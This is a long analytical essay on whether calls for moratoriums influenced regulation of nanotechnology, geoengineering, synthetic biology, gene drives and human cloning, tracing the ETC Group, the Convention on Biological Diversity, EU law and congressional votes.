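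Toxicologists could help end a moratorium on nanoparticles in sunscreen, but the group's demand about molecular manufacturing raised a question they could not settle, which was who should control the manufacture of matter. *The Big Down* (2003) argued that molecular manufacturing must not proceed "even in the laboratory" without broad social understanding and assessment. The report also discussed monopoly, unemployment and the effects on poor countries, and it proposed an international convention to evaluate new technologies in general.

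Critics tended to attack the broadest version of the proposed moratorium. *The Smaller the Better*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, described an "immediate, comprehensive global moratorium on the development of nanotechnology". According to Nanotechnology Now, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which thought molecular manufacturing likely and dangerous, warned that a complete moratorium would drive research underground and create a black market. The officials and observers who spoke to Semiconductor Digest (2003) credited the report with raising important questions but considered its recommendations misguided.

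### Grey goo and the Prince of Wales

The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing, warned in 1986 that machines able to copy themselves might turn everything in their path into "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy revived the fear in *Wired* magazine in 2000. In November 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of escaped nanorobots, and *The Big Down* came out two months later.

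The timing helped the ETC Group get attention but confused its message. The group had itself written about grey goo and about "green goo", its name for engineered microorganisms that do the work of machines and then multiply out of control. The Kurzweil Library's *From Nanotechnology's Sidelines, One More Warning* (2003), a summary of a New York Times article, highlighted the green goo. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* moved from Joy to Crichton to the ETC Group as if they were making the same case, although the group based its call for a moratorium on the possible toxicity of products already on sale.

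In the spring of 2003 British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried too. One described him in its headline as launching a "crusade against 'grey goo' science". He was already a well-known opponent of GM crops, so his interest encouraged people to compare the two technologies. In July 2004 he wrote an article denying that he had ever used the phrase "grey goo" or believed that robots would eat the planet. Newspapers instead reported that he had quoted a retired engineering professor who thought nanotechnology might well bring upsets like thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects.

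Scientists could dismiss grey goo easily. Drexler himself argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not require self-copying machines. The association with grey goo probably made the ETC Group look less credible, as radical demands can. But it also made a minister deal with nanotechnology. Lord Sainsbury, Britain's science minister, commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in June 2003, within two months of the headlines. He had said publicly that the government was determined not to let nanotechnology become a media scare to rival the one over GM crops. Corporate Watch claimed that he wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe.

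### The demand, the report and the reply

The academies published their report in July 2004, and the government replied in February 2005. The table compares the report and the reply with what the ETC Group had asked for.

| Subject | ETC Group, 2002–2003 | Academies, July 2004 | Government, February 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Halt to commercial production of new nanomaterials | No halt, but regulators should treat nanoparticles as new chemicals | Existing chemicals rules stay, with extra tests case by case |
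| Consumer products | No new ones during the halt | Full safety assessment of nanoparticle ingredients before sale, and labels | Existing rules, which ministers would change if reviews found gaps |
| Release into the environment | Halt | Prohibit uses such as cleaning groundwater until research shows they are worthwhile | The minister thought existing rules covered it |
| Laboratories and factories | Halt to laboratory use of synthetic nanoparticles | Treat nanoparticles as if hazardous and keep them out of waste | Existing workplace law, with a review by the safety regulator |
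| New institutions | International convention on new technologies | Research centre on toxicity | Group to coordinate research, without new money |

Each of the academies' restrictions covers part of what the ETC Group had wanted to stop. In *UK Report* (2004), the group claimed that the academies had vindicated it and that they seemed to have rejected a moratorium for political rather than scientific reasons. The group wrote "De facto moratorium?" next to the recommendation on consumer ingredients. Corporate Watch's *Nanotech Report Raises Red Flags* used the phrase without the question mark.

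Ryan, who had served on the working group, called the report "a welcome dose of common sense". He considered it cautious and pragmatic. There was no evidence of significant health risks, he said, but that did not prove there was no risk. He wanted a large increase in funding for toxicity research.

Ryan's reading fits the recommendations better, because they all concern particles that might get loose and enter a body, not particles fixed inside a solid material, where exposure is unlikely. Politics also isn't needed to explain why the academies preferred assessment to a halt. An assessment stops one ingredient until its maker supplies evidence, while a halt stops all of them, including those toxicologists already know a good deal about. The academies also kept to a narrow question, and one of the report's authors told Corporate Watch that they "chose not to deal with all the problems of industrial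 capitalism".

The ETC Group could still reasonably claim to have raised the subject. Its paper *Nanotech* (2004), issued three weeks before the academies reported, observed that people in Europe and North America were openly discussing risks that had hardly been mentionable a year before. Part of that change came from the academies' own inquiry, which followed the publicity.

In its reply, the government dropped most of the academies' caution. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who generally favoured nanotechnology, went to the launch expecting ministers to accept the report in full. He found "warm words and promises of more reviews and more committees". Ministers had agreed in general terms with specific recommendations and then avoided them. Jones left agreeing with the ETC Group more than he had ever expected to. Ann Dowling, who had chaired the working group, was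 disappointed that there was no new money for research.

At the launch, Jim Thomas of the ETC Group argued that the academies had rejected a moratorium because they expected quick changes to the regulations, and that those changes had turned into reviews. He asked the minister, Sainsbury, what he would do about nanoparticle products already on sale. According to Jones, Sainsbury answered that people already live with natural nanoparticles, and that society would "grind to a complete halt if we stopped everything". Thomas had not asked him to stop everything. Sainsbury used the most extreme version of the demand to avoid a modest question about sunscreen, an example of discredit by association.

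The academies had rejected a moratorium on the assumption that proper regulation and research would follow. In 2007 the government's Council for Science and Technology found that ministers had spent an average of about £600,000 a year on research into the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. The academies had asked for £5 million to £6 million a year for a research centre alone. They did not respond to the shortfall by asking for a moratorium.

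One restriction that did take hold was a voluntary British moratorium on using iron nanoparticles to clean groundwater. Specialists in polluted land were still describing it in the 2010s. Few companies wanted to use the nanoparticles and other methods existed, so the moratorium placed little burden on industry.

### Voluntary schemes and a false alarm

Britain's environment department asked companies in September 2006 to report which nanomaterials they made and what they knew about the hazards. The voluntary scheme ran for two years and received about a dozen submissions. The EPA began a similar scheme in 2008, and about thirty companies and trade associations took part. The agency estimated that their reports omitted about 90 percent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market.

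By 2006 no government was considering a general halt, so companies did not risk one by ignoring the questionnaire. Answering it could reveal trade secrets or draw attention to a product that nobody had asked about. In 2008 Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution also rejected a moratorium, but it recommended making the reporting compulsory, which ministers did not do.

The chemical company DuPont had more to lose than most if a nanomaterial proved as harmful as asbestos. In 2005 it began working with Environmental Defense, a large and moderate American environmental group, and in June 2007 they published the Nano Risk Framework. A company that follows the framework describes the material and its intended use, traces it from manufacture to disposal, and evaluates the hazards and likely exposure at each stage. It then decides whether to go ahead, records its reasons, and reviews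 the decision when new evidence appears. Where data are missing, it must assume a reasonable worst case.

DuPont tried the framework on three materials, including the iron used to clean groundwater. It decided not to consider the iron for its own sites until it knew more about what the reactions leave behind. The framework therefore had some influence on decisions within a company that wanted to use it.

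Other campaigners rejected the draft before the final version came out. In April 2007 a coalition that included the ETC Group, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO published an open letter calling it fundamentally flawed. They objected that it was voluntary, that DuPont and Environmental Defense had drafted it without involving the workers and communities most exposed, and that it would delay binding rules. The ETC Group had raised the same concern about delay two years earlier over a proposed international code of conduct, which it thought governments favoured "primarily as a measure to pre-empt rigorous regulations and public controversy".

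Nothing DuPont published shows that it chose to partner with Environmental Defense because it feared a halt. The ETC Group's demand may have made Environmental Defense a more attractive partner, as a theorist of radical flanks might expect, but asbestos lawsuits were reason enough for a chemical company to be careful. The coalition also doesn't divide neatly into moderates and radicals, since it included the AFL-CIO, which is not a fringe group. Coalition members wanted compulsory rules, and many had never asked for a general moratorium.

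The ETC Group's best opportunity to press for a moratorium came in March 2006, when about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom and glass sealant called Magic Nano. Six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs, and the manufacturer withdrew the spray within days. The ETC Group renewed its call in April, but in May Germany's risk assessment institute announced that the product contained no nanoparticles. Its makers had thought the word "nano" would help to sell it. Although the product had hurt people, an incident that might have changed policy became an argument against alarmism.

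### The United States

President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for research over four years and did not restrict any products. It also required the research programme to study ethical, legal and environmental concerns and to seek the public's views, for example through citizens' panels.

The ETC Group had published *The Big Down* eleven months earlier, and witnesses at a House hearing that April discussed a possible public backlash. But federal science officials had held a workshop on the social implications of nanotechnology in September 2000, and the government began funding a centre for environmental nanotechnology at Rice University in 2001. Both came before the first call for a moratorium, so American interest in nanotechnology's social and environmental effects cannot have begun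 with that call.

In December 2006, Berkeley, California, adopted the first American rule aimed specifically at nanoparticles. It required businesses that make or use manufactured nanoparticles to disclose what they know about the particles' toxicity and how they will handle, contain and dispose of them safely. City officials who dealt with hazardous materials had become concerned about a new federal nanoscience laboratory nearby, although the city could not apply its rule there. No campaign for a halt seems to have prompted the rule, which suggests that officials can adopt precautionary rules without one.

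Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the council had halted some recombinant DNA research in 1976, considered copying Berkeley. In 2008 its public health department advised against a new ordinance and suggested surveying local firms and helping them handle nanomaterials safely. Cambridge was dealing with the same science as Berkeley and had a longer history of regulating laboratories. It had no mayor demanding a ban this time, and it chose a milder response than in 1976.

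### How Europe came to write binding rules

The European Commission also began with voluntary measures. In February 2008 it adopted a code of conduct for nanotechnology research under which researchers should avoid putting nano-objects into food, toys or cosmetics until studies of long-term safety were available. This was close to a moratorium in substance, but it was not binding. That June the Commission concluded that existing law covered the risks in principle.

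The European Parliament disagreed, and in April 2009 it asked the Commission to review all the relevant legislation. It had already obtained specific provisions on nanomaterials in the new cosmetics law, where the Commission's original draft had nothing comparable. The EU adopted this law, the Cosmetics Regulation, in November 2009, and it applied in full from July 2013. Companies must notify the Commission six months before they sell most cosmetics that contain nanomaterials, and the Commission can ask its scientific committee to assess them. Labels must show the word "nano" in brackets after the name of each nanomaterial. Colourants, preservatives and sunscreen filters need explicit approval in their nano form.

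The academies' 2004 recommendations included labels and safety checks before sale. In 2006 Friends of the Earth asked for a moratorium on new personal care products with engineered nanomaterials, so European legislators had heard a recent call for a halt that was specific to cosmetics. They chose to require notification instead. This is the best candidate in the history of nanotechnology for a case in which a rejected call for a moratorium led to stricter law. But Europe was also adopting a general system for chemicals, under which companies have to supply safety data before they sell a substance, and members of Parliament could present the nano provisions as filling a gap in it. Showing that the moratorium call mattered would require evidence from the negotiations that it changed votes.

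Chemicals law took longer to change. REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, came into force in 2007 without mentioning nanomaterials. The EU amended its annexes in 2018, and since January 2020 companies that register a substance must describe its nanoforms and supply safety information relevant to them. These requirements took effect sixteen years after the academies asked regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and they only partly met that request, because a nanoform remains part of the registration for the ordinary substance.

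The current position in 2026 differs widely between countries:

- **European Union:** the cosmetics and chemicals rules remain in force, and there are also specific rules for nanomaterials in food and in biocides. In 2024 the EU prohibited several nanomaterials in cosmetics, including forms of gold, platinum, copper and silver, after its scientific committee could not rule out a risk. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the advance notification for cosmetics as part of a wider simplification of chemicals law.
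- **France:** since 2013 companies have had to declare each year any substance that they make, import or distribute as nanoparticles in quantities of 100 grams or more.
- **Great Britain:** the cosmetics labels and the REACH requirements carried over from EU law after Brexit.
- **United States:** a 2017 EPA rule required companies to report on certain nanoscale materials once. The EPA reviews carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, but there is no general approval system for nanomaterials.

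None of these is a general moratorium. The 2024 prohibitions come closest to what the ETC Group wanted for cosmetics, but they followed assessments of individual ingredients.

### Was it really fear of another GM?

People who worked on nanotechnology in the early 2000s often talked about GM crops. Ryan wrote that it would be irresponsible to repeat the "GM debacle". Vicki Colvin, who directed the Rice University centre, argued that visible early work on toxicity could help nanotechnology avoid the fate of GM foods. Scientific American's *Nanotech* warned in 2003 of a public backlash, citing Europe's treatment of GM crops. If officials and companies acted because they feared a similar backlash, the ETC Group's call for a moratorium might have made no difference.

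Fear of losing public trust helps explain why the British government commissioned independent experts, held public discussions and asked industry to be open. Ryan's lessons from the GM dispute were that scientists should be franker about uncertainty and that the public should have more say in strategy, but these lessons did not cover how to regulate particles. The toxicology better explains why the academies worried about loose nanoparticles and why European law requires companies to report the particles' size, shape and surface properties.

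Fear of another GM dispute also led people to opposite conclusions. A minister can bring in strict rules early, so that the public has a reason to trust the product, or keep the subject quiet and hope that nobody notices. Britain started with the first approach and moved towards the second, perhaps because it faced little public pressure. When the academies reported, fewer than 30 percent of British people had heard of nanotechnology. American officials also knew about the European crop dispute, and Congress mostly gave them money for research.

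However, companies feared a repeat of GM crops because they had lost the European market, partly through the work of campaigners. To that extent, early caution about nanotechnology was a delayed effect of the moratorium campaign against those crops. That campaign also made the ETC Group harder to ignore. When its eighty-page report *The Big Down* appeared, Semiconductor Digest described the group as having "helped quash" GM products in Europe and Africa.

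But the campaign against GM crops was only one cause of the European market's collapse, along with mad cow disease and competition between supermarkets. The GM dispute was also not the only precedent that worried people. Britain's Trades Union Congress titled its paper on nanotechnology "the new asbestos", and asbestos became a byword for industrial negligence because it killed people, not because anybody campaigned for a moratorium. A chemical company or an insurer could have drawn the same lesson from asbestos even if nobody had ever objected to GM food.

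Without the ETC Group, the British study would probably have come later, because there would have been less for Sainsbury to defer. The academies would have had much the same evidence whenever they started, and there is little reason to think they would have recommended less. The crop campaign had a real delayed effect, but this cannot be counted as a second success for moratorium calls in general, because it was a continuation of the first success, weakened by time and mixed with other fears.

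## What happened when campaigners asked treaty bodies for a halt?

The ETC Group could not persuade any government to halt nanotechnology, but it had more success with the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 United Nations treaty on the conservation and use of species and ecosystems. From the late 1990s, the group and its allies asked the treaty's members to stop a series of technologies: seeds engineered to be sterile, ocean fertilisation, geoengineering, synthetic biology and gene drives.

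Treaty bodies gave campaigners something close to a moratorium on the first three technologies. On synthetic biology and gene drives, they called for caution and risk assessment instead, although the campaigners' coalition was larger and more experienced by then.

### How the Convention decides

The 196 parties to the Convention (195 countries and the European Union) meet about every two years as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. They have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so a decision passes only if no party formally objects. Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets and bargain until the brackets are gone. A single delegation can therefore block a moratorium or the repeal of one already adopted.

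The treaty is binding, but decisions its parties take at a COP generally are not. Most begin with a verb such as "invites", "urges" or "recommends", and no court or inspector enforces them. The UN General Assembly's 2005 declaration on human cloning is also non-binding. A COP decision matters if a government copies it into national law, or if campaigners can embarrass a government by quoting it.

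The United States signed the Convention in 1993, but the Senate has never approved it. American officials attend as observers, so they can speak and lobby but cannot block a decision. A halt was easier to adopt without a veto from the government with the largest biotechnology industry. But it was also less useful, because the treaty did not cover the American companies and universities that did much of the work in question.

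The table compares the main demands with what the parties adopted. A conditional restriction, unlike a halt, lets each project go ahead once it has passed its own assessment.

| Technology and year | Demand | Operative words | Type of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile seeds, 2000 and 2006 | Ban | Products "should not be approved by Parties for field testing" until data justify it | Halt, as a recommendation |
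| Ocean fertilisation, 2008 | Halt | Governments should ensure that activities "do not take place" until science and global controls are adequate | Halt, except for small coastal studies |
| Geoengineering, 2010 | Halt, including outdoor experiments | "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" until science justifies them | Halt, as guidance, except for small controlled studies |
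| Synthetic biology, 2010 | Halt to release and commercial use | "apply the precautionary approach" to field releases | Request for caution |
| Gene drives, 2016 | Halt to development and release | Earlier advice on synthetic biology "can also apply" | Request for caution |
| Gene drives, 2018 | Halt to release | "only consider introducing" the organisms after risk assessment | Conditional restriction |

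### Terminator seeds

In March 1998 the cotton seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make crops produce sterile seeds. A gene for a toxin would switch on late in the seed's development and kill the embryo. Farmers could still sell the harvest, but they would have to buy new seed every year. The ETC Group, known as RAFI until 2001, called this "Terminator" technology and wanted governments to ban it.

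The parties' 2000 decision amounted to a moratorium, though it was only a recommendation. In January 2006 Australia, supported by Canada and New Zealand, pushed at a preparatory meeting for wording that would let governments consider field tests case by case. Campaigners believed this would end the moratorium, and small farmers protested at the COP in Curitiba, Brazil, that March. The parties dropped the new wording and reaffirmed the 2000 text. Deciding by consensus helped the campaigners, because their opponents needed every party's agreement to weaken the existing text.

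No company is known to have sold Terminator seeds. But in October 1999, seven months before the first decision, Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised not to commercialise them. The decision therefore could not have prompted the pledge. The public campaign probably did, and the head of the Rockefeller Foundation had also urged the company to give up the technology. India in 2001 and Brazil in 2005 then passed national laws, which had the legal force that the Convention's text lacked.

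The companies lost little, because patents, contracts and hybrid varieties, whose offspring perform poorly, already discouraged farmers from saving seed. The technology mainly benefited seed companies, so few governments had a reason to defend it.

### Iron in the ocean and mirrors in the sky

Adding iron to some parts of the sea makes plankton grow faster, and they absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. In 2007 Planktos, an American company that hoped to sell carbon credits, planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands. It gave up in February 2008, blaming its failure to raise money on a campaign by opponents of carbon offsets. The parties adopted their decision on ocean fertilisation three months later, so here too the campaign had its effect before the treaty text existed.

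The decision had its first test in January 2009, when German and Indian scientists set out to fertilise about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean. Germany's environment ministry wanted to stop them because the Convention's text exempted only small studies in coastal waters. The research ministry commissioned environmental reviews and let the experiment proceed. In 2012 a company working with a Haida village spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds off western Canada, although Canada, like Germany, was a party to the Convention.

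In 2010 the parties extended the idea to geoengineering in general. This includes removing carbon dioxide from the air, which works slowly, and reflecting sunlight, which Herzog and Parson say could cool the Earth within a year or so. *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (Roguski, 2026), a blog post by an opponent of geoengineering, reproduces the relevant paragraph of the parties' decision. The paragraph allows small-scale studies in a "controlled setting" if they are necessary to gather specific data and have passed an environmental assessment. Campaigners usually leave out the sentence that introduces it, in which the parties only invited governments "to consider the guidance below".

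Herzog and Parson found in 2016 that research funders, under pressure from both sides, had avoided major programmes, and that a few small experiments had gone ahead with private money, under unclear regulation or with their purpose concealed. They also counted eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, some from people who cautiously supported the technology. The Convention's decision was probably not the main reason for the funders' caution, because American funders were cautious too and the United States had not joined the treaty. The general controversy, which campaigners had helped to create, is a better explanation.

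British scientists abandoned one outdoor test in 2012. Their project, SPICE, was to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high, to learn how a system for spraying particles might work. The funders postponed the test in 2011 so that the team could consult the public, while the ETC Group and about fifty other organisations demanded its cancellation. When the project's leader called off the test, he cited the lack of rules for such research and a patent application by people connected with the project.

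### Why did SCoPEx end?

The Harvard scientists Frank Keutsch and David Keith wanted to study how reflective particles behave in the stratosphere. In their Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), a balloon would rise to about 20 kilometres and release up to two kilograms of a mineral dust such as calcium carbonate, far too little to change the climate. It would then fly back through the plume to measure it.

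The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested only the balloon's equipment and released nothing. In February the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, and three Swedish environmental groups asked for its cancellation. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami and argued that the technology was too dangerous to develop. Within weeks the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew, and the project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. SCoPEx never flew, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024.

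Opponents claim the credit, and the evidence supports them on the cancelled flight in Sweden, because both the launch company and the committee changed course soon after the objection. It is less clear why the team did not fly somewhere else during the next three years. Keith moved to the University of Chicago in 2023, and Keutsch said he wanted to pursue other research. The project had also missed launch dates in the American Southwest before the Saami objected.

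Harvard's own procedures also made the experiment easier to stop. The team had announced its plans years in advance and accepted an advisory committee that could recommend delay. A less open group might have flown a small balloon before anyone noticed. The American start-up Make Sunsets did roughly that in Mexico in 2022, when it released balloons containing small amounts of sulphur dioxide. Opposition to SCoPEx may therefore have stopped the scientists who were most willing to consult, though partly because consultation in Sweden had been so poor.

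At most, campaigners could use the Convention's text as an argument. A flight that released nothing was hardly geoengineering, and even the later release might have qualified as a small controlled study. The United States was also not a party to the Convention, though Sweden was.

### Governments go in different directions

The 2010 decision had a clearer influence in Mexico. In January 2023, after the Make Sunsets launches, the environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It cited the Convention's moratorium among its reasons, although the moratorium has no legal force.

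Some of the strictest laws come from American states, which the Convention does not cover. In 2024, Tennessee banned releasing chemicals to alter the weather, temperature or sunlight. Florida followed in 2025 with fines of up to $100,000, and repealed its system for licensing weather modification. Many supporters of these laws believe that aircraft already secretly spray the population, a conspiracy theory with little connection to the ETC Group's campaign.

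Britain is a party to the Convention, but in 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments. The exemption in the 2010 text allows such work, so Britain can fund the experiments while supporting the moratorium.

Demands for a stricter global rule have also made modest steps harder to agree on. In early 2024, Switzerland proposed that the UN Environment Assembly set up an expert group on solar geoengineering. African countries and some others wanted the assembly to discourage use of the technology instead, while the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed new restrictions. Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

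### Prudent vigilance

Synthetic biology means designing and building new biological parts and organisms, or redesigning existing ones. On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had put a complete genome built from chemicals into a bacterial cell, which then multiplied. President Barack Obama asked his bioethics commission to study the field the same day, and the ETC Group called for a moratorium.

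The commission heard from Venter and Jim Thomas of the ETC Group. In December it reported that it would be imprudent either to declare a moratorium until all risks were known or to "let science rip". It recommended "prudent vigilance", meaning assessing benefits and risks before and after projects begin. It wanted the government to coordinate its agencies better, check for gaps in the law and ensure that scientists assessed risks before releasing organisms. It also suggested research on built-in safeguards, such as genes that kill an organism if it escapes.

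The commission was unusually explicit for an official body in choosing a position between a halt and no action. But it saw no need for new regulation at that stage, so its position was close to existing policy. The call for a moratorium gave the commission an option to reject and may have made vigilance sound more balanced, but it produced no binding rules. Venter's announcement is enough to explain why Obama wanted a report.

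Campaigners replied in March 2012 with *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, drafted by Friends of the Earth, the International Center for Technology Assessment and the ETC Group and endorsed by 111 organisations. *The Principles* rejected self-regulation and demanded a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms until governments had specific, mandatory rules. They also called for protection for workers, public participation and manufacturers' liability for harm. The American government did not adopt the moratorium or pass a law specifically for synthetic biology.

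The Convention's parties went somewhat further than the commission. In 2014 they urged governments to have effective systems for regulating releases and to approve field trials only after a risk assessment. Many countries already required this for genetically modified organisms, so the decision mainly confirmed that existing rules should also cover synthetic organisms.

### Gene drives

An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. This means it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

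Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. Before the Convention on Biological Diversity's conference in Cancún in December 2016, more than 160 groups called for a moratorium on gene drives, partly because nobody knew how to recall one once it was spreading. The parties did little more than note that their earlier advice on synthetic biology might also apply to gene drives.

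The 2018 negotiations provide the best evidence that a demand for a halt influenced the milder text that replaced it. A July draft offered governments the option, in square brackets, to "refrain from" releasing organisms with gene drives. In November the parties removed those words and agreed on conditions: a case-by-case risk assessment, measures to limit harm and, where appropriate, the consent or involvement of Indigenous peoples and local communities. Supporters of a moratorium had kept a halt under discussion, and the final text gave them part of what they wanted. They cannot take credit for all of it, because case-by-case assessment was standard practice and the Convention already had guidelines on consent.

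African governments were among the most important opponents of a moratorium on gene drives. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa, according to World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*. Sterile seeds had offered poor countries almost nothing, but a gene drive might save lives there, so campaigners from Europe and North America found it much harder to present the halt as a defence of the poor against industry.

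Funders also continued to support gene-drive research. In 2017 the American funder Open Philanthropy gave $17.5 million to Target Malaria, a research consortium developing gene-drive mosquitoes with major support from the Gates Foundation. Emails that campaigners obtained that year showed that the Gates Foundation had also paid a public relations firm, Emerging Ag, to help organise researchers and other supporters for the Convention's talks.

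Still, nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito anywhere. UA.News reports that Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030, which suggests the research is not finished. The consortium's worst setback was in Burkina Faso, where the authorities, citing biosafety, limited results and scientific sovereignty, suspended its activities in August 2025 and later ended the project. Local campaigners had been asking for a moratorium, but the military government had its own reasons to distrust a foreign project.

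### The votes of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the dispute reached the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, public agencies and conservation groups. Its resolutions do not bind governments, but conservationists take them seriously. In 2016 its members had decided that the organisation should not endorse gene-drive research until it had assessed the implications.

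Nine years later, at a congress in Abu Dhabi, members rejected a motion for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a new policy for synthetic biology, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports. The moratorium failed by one vote, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*, and 88 percent then supported the policy, under which members would evaluate each use individually.

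The policy won by so much that many members who wanted a pause must also have accepted it. But the IUCN had asked for such a policy in 2021, so the defeated motion did not create it. Revive & Restore, a Californian group that wants to use biotechnology in conservation, blamed the motion on a "small group of anti-GMO activists". This is hard to believe because the vote on the motion was so close, and more than 100 scientists and policy experts later signed a letter in favour of a moratorium, according to Truthdig.

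Supporters of synthetic biology had already gained ground at the Convention on Biological Diversity. In 2022 the parties set up what a Convention presentation calls "a process for broad and regular horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment" of the technology. Two years later they decided to write an action plan to help countries acquire the technology and the skills to use it, according to the Convention's *Synthetic Biology* page. They also welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. In its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research praised the guidance as balanced, partly because it considers benefits to human health as well as risks.

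The action plan was still in dispute in August 2026. The draft in the Convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026) did not settle whether the parties would adopt the plan or only take note of it, or whether they would call it voluntary. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* reported that delegates repeatedly defended case-by-case assessment but disagreed about precaution.

The parties settled the matter at their next COP, in Yerevan, Armenia, which ended on 31 October. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they approved all the major texts, unlike in 2024, when so many delegates went home that the talks had to resume months later. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists decisions on synthetic biology, risk assessment of modified organisms and marine biodiversity. It does not announce a new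 moratorium or mention geoengineering or gene drives.

### Did the campaigners gain or lose ground?

Campaigners won less with each new technology but kept most of their earlier gains. The decisions on Terminator seeds and geoengineering have stood for 26 and 16 years, partly because repealing them requires consensus. For the same reason, old texts are weak evidence of current opinion. Britain and other countries that fund research might not agree to the geoengineering paragraph if it were up for adoption today.

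The early halts were also easy for governments to accept. In 2000 and 2010 they gave up technologies that hardly anyone was ready to use, and they got credit for caution. By 2018 gene drives had the support of organised researchers, wealthy funders and governments that wanted the option of using them. The campaigners' opponents had also learned from them how to influence the Convention.

Some of the campaigners' requests have become milder. Third World Network, a Malaysia-based campaign group and one of the Convention's most persistent critics, asked in *Horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment* (2024) for help so that developing countries could assess synthetic biology themselves. Its main request before the Yerevan meeting, in *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026), was to focus the action plan on assessment, governance and regulation. On synthetic biology, the group was by then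 trying to make sure that countries could carry out the case-by-case assessments that governments had once offered as the alternative to a halt. Other groups still want a moratorium on gene drives.

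## Did calls for a halt help or prevent agreement on cloning, embryo editing and dangerous viruses?

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Most politicians soon agreed that cloning a child should be a crime. Yet the United States still has no federal law against it, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. In both cases some people wanted to ban all human cloning and others only the birth of cloned children, and each side blocked the other's ban.

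### Two bans in Congress

To clone an animal, scientists replace an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its genes, with the nucleus of a body cell. In reproductive cloning, they place the resulting embryo in a womb. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, they take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. Anti-abortion groups opposed both. Most scientists and the biotechnology industry opposed only reproductive cloning, because they hoped stem cells would help treat diabetes, Parkinson's and other diseases.

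The first response to the cloning of Dolly the sheep was a moratorium, which caused little trouble. Within two weeks of the news, President Bill Clinton cut off federal money for cloning human beings and asked privately funded scientists to hold off while a commission studied the ethics. Herzog and Parson recount that the industry's trade association agreed at once but urged him to oppose hasty laws that might also stop valuable research. The commission recommended a narrow law prohibiting reproductive cloning for three to five years.

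Then in January 1998 a Chicago scientist, Richard Seed, said he intended to clone a human, and rival bills reached Congress. The table lists the main votes. A "total" ban also covers research cloning.

| Vote | Ban | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, February 1998 | Total | 42 | 54 | Fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate |
| House, July 2001 | Reproductive only | 178 | 249 | Failed |
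| House, July 2001 | Total | 265 | 162 | Passed, but the Senate never voted |
| House, February 2003 | Reproductive only | 174 | 231 | Failed |
| House, February 2003 | Total | 241 | 155 | Passed, but the Senate never voted |
| House, June 2007 | Reproductive only | 204 | 213 | Failed (needed two-thirds) |

The narrow ban had only lukewarm support in 1998. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*, the biotechnology industry officially supported it but did nothing to get it passed once the total ban was blocked. Senator Edward Kennedy, one of its sponsors, told colleagues there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow". The Center campaigns for stricter control of human genetic technology, so it has a reason to blame industry, but Kennedy's remark is in the official record.

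By 2001 two teams had announced plans to clone people, and cloning seemed closer. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* reported that the Senate was almost evenly divided in 2002, with about a dozen members undecided. In June supporters of the total ban suggested a moratorium instead of a permanent prohibition, and supporters of research cloning considered regulating it more tightly, but neither concession broke the deadlock.

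President George W. Bush's bioethics council had a similar disagreement. In July 2002 it unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning and voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* explains that two of the ten had no ethical objection to the research but wanted more time for discussion. The moratorium won support from members who would not have backed a ban on research cloning, but Congress did not adopt it.

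### The same split at the United Nations

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning. They left out research cloning because they did not expect countries to agree on it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The United States and Spain wanted a total ban.

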